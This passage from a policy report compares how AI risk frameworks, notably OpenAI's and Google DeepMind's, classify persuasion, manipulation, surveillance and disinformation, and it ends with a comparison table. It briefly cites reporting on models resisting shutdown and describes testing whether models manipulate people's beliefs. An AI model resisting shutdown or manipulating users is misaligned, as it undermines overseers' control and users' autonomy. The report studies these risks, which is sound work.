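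Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe gave Fortune (2025) a more neutral reading, suggesting that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue. OpenAI was still using the framework in August 2026, and applied it to Astra, a model it had not yet released, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also has a separate Frontier Governance Framework, to which ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a minor change that month. Removing persuasion from one framework therefore does not prove that OpenAI has stopped assessing it.

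In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added the risk that OpenAI had dropped, introducing a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. This is a level of ability at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quoted a company representative as saying that new tests for this ability included human participants.

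Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) still includes the manipulation threshold. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, and if this would reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage. The framework lists manipulation, but not surveillance, among the areas where severe risks seem most likely to arise, and cites early research as its reason for including manipulation.

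Google DeepMind starts from premises similar to OpenAI's. It expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly than other kinds and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. But it treats these as reasons to avoid very costly protections against model theft, while OpenAI treated the need for social solutions as part of its case for removing the category. The companies may therefore disagree more about what belongs in a framework for severe risks than about how persuasion works.

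Manipulation also suits this kind of framework because a company can test a model for it. In a study that Google DeepMind (2026) described in March, researchers recorded people's attitudes and randomly assigned them to use no AI, a model with explicit steering, or a model without it. The researchers then measured attitudes again and tested whether behaviour had changed. An equivalent test for surveillance is harder to design. A developer can measure how well a model finds dissent in messages, but the harm depends largely on who holds the messages and what powers they have, neither of which is a property of the model.

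### The groupings side by side

In this table, "intent" means that somebody must be trying to cause the harm.

| Taxonomy | Sorts by | Disinformation | Surveillance | Influence | Intent required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subdomain 4.1 | Type of hazard or harm | In 4.1 | In 4.1, with some state surveillance in 6.1 | In 4.1, including propaganda and censorship | Yes |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Area of harm from language models | A separate malicious use | A separate malicious use, joined with censorship | Divided between disinformation, censorship and fraud | Yes, for malicious uses |
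| Brundage and colleagues | What an attack threatens | Political security | Political security | Political security | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Cause of a catastrophe | Mainly persuasive AIs | Concentration of power | Both of these parts | Yes by definition, but not in every example |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | How a risk arises | No separate category | No category among malicious uses | Malicious use | Yes, for malicious use |
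| European Commission's Code | Systemic risk from advanced models | Within harmful manipulation | Not named | Harmful manipulation | A purpose, but not expressly a malicious actor |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Capabilities that could cause severe harm | No separate category | No separate category | Persuasion, until April 2025 | No, it tracks capabilities |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Capabilities that could cause severe harm | No separate category | No separate category | Harmful manipulation, on an exploratory basis | Yes, because it is a form of misuse |
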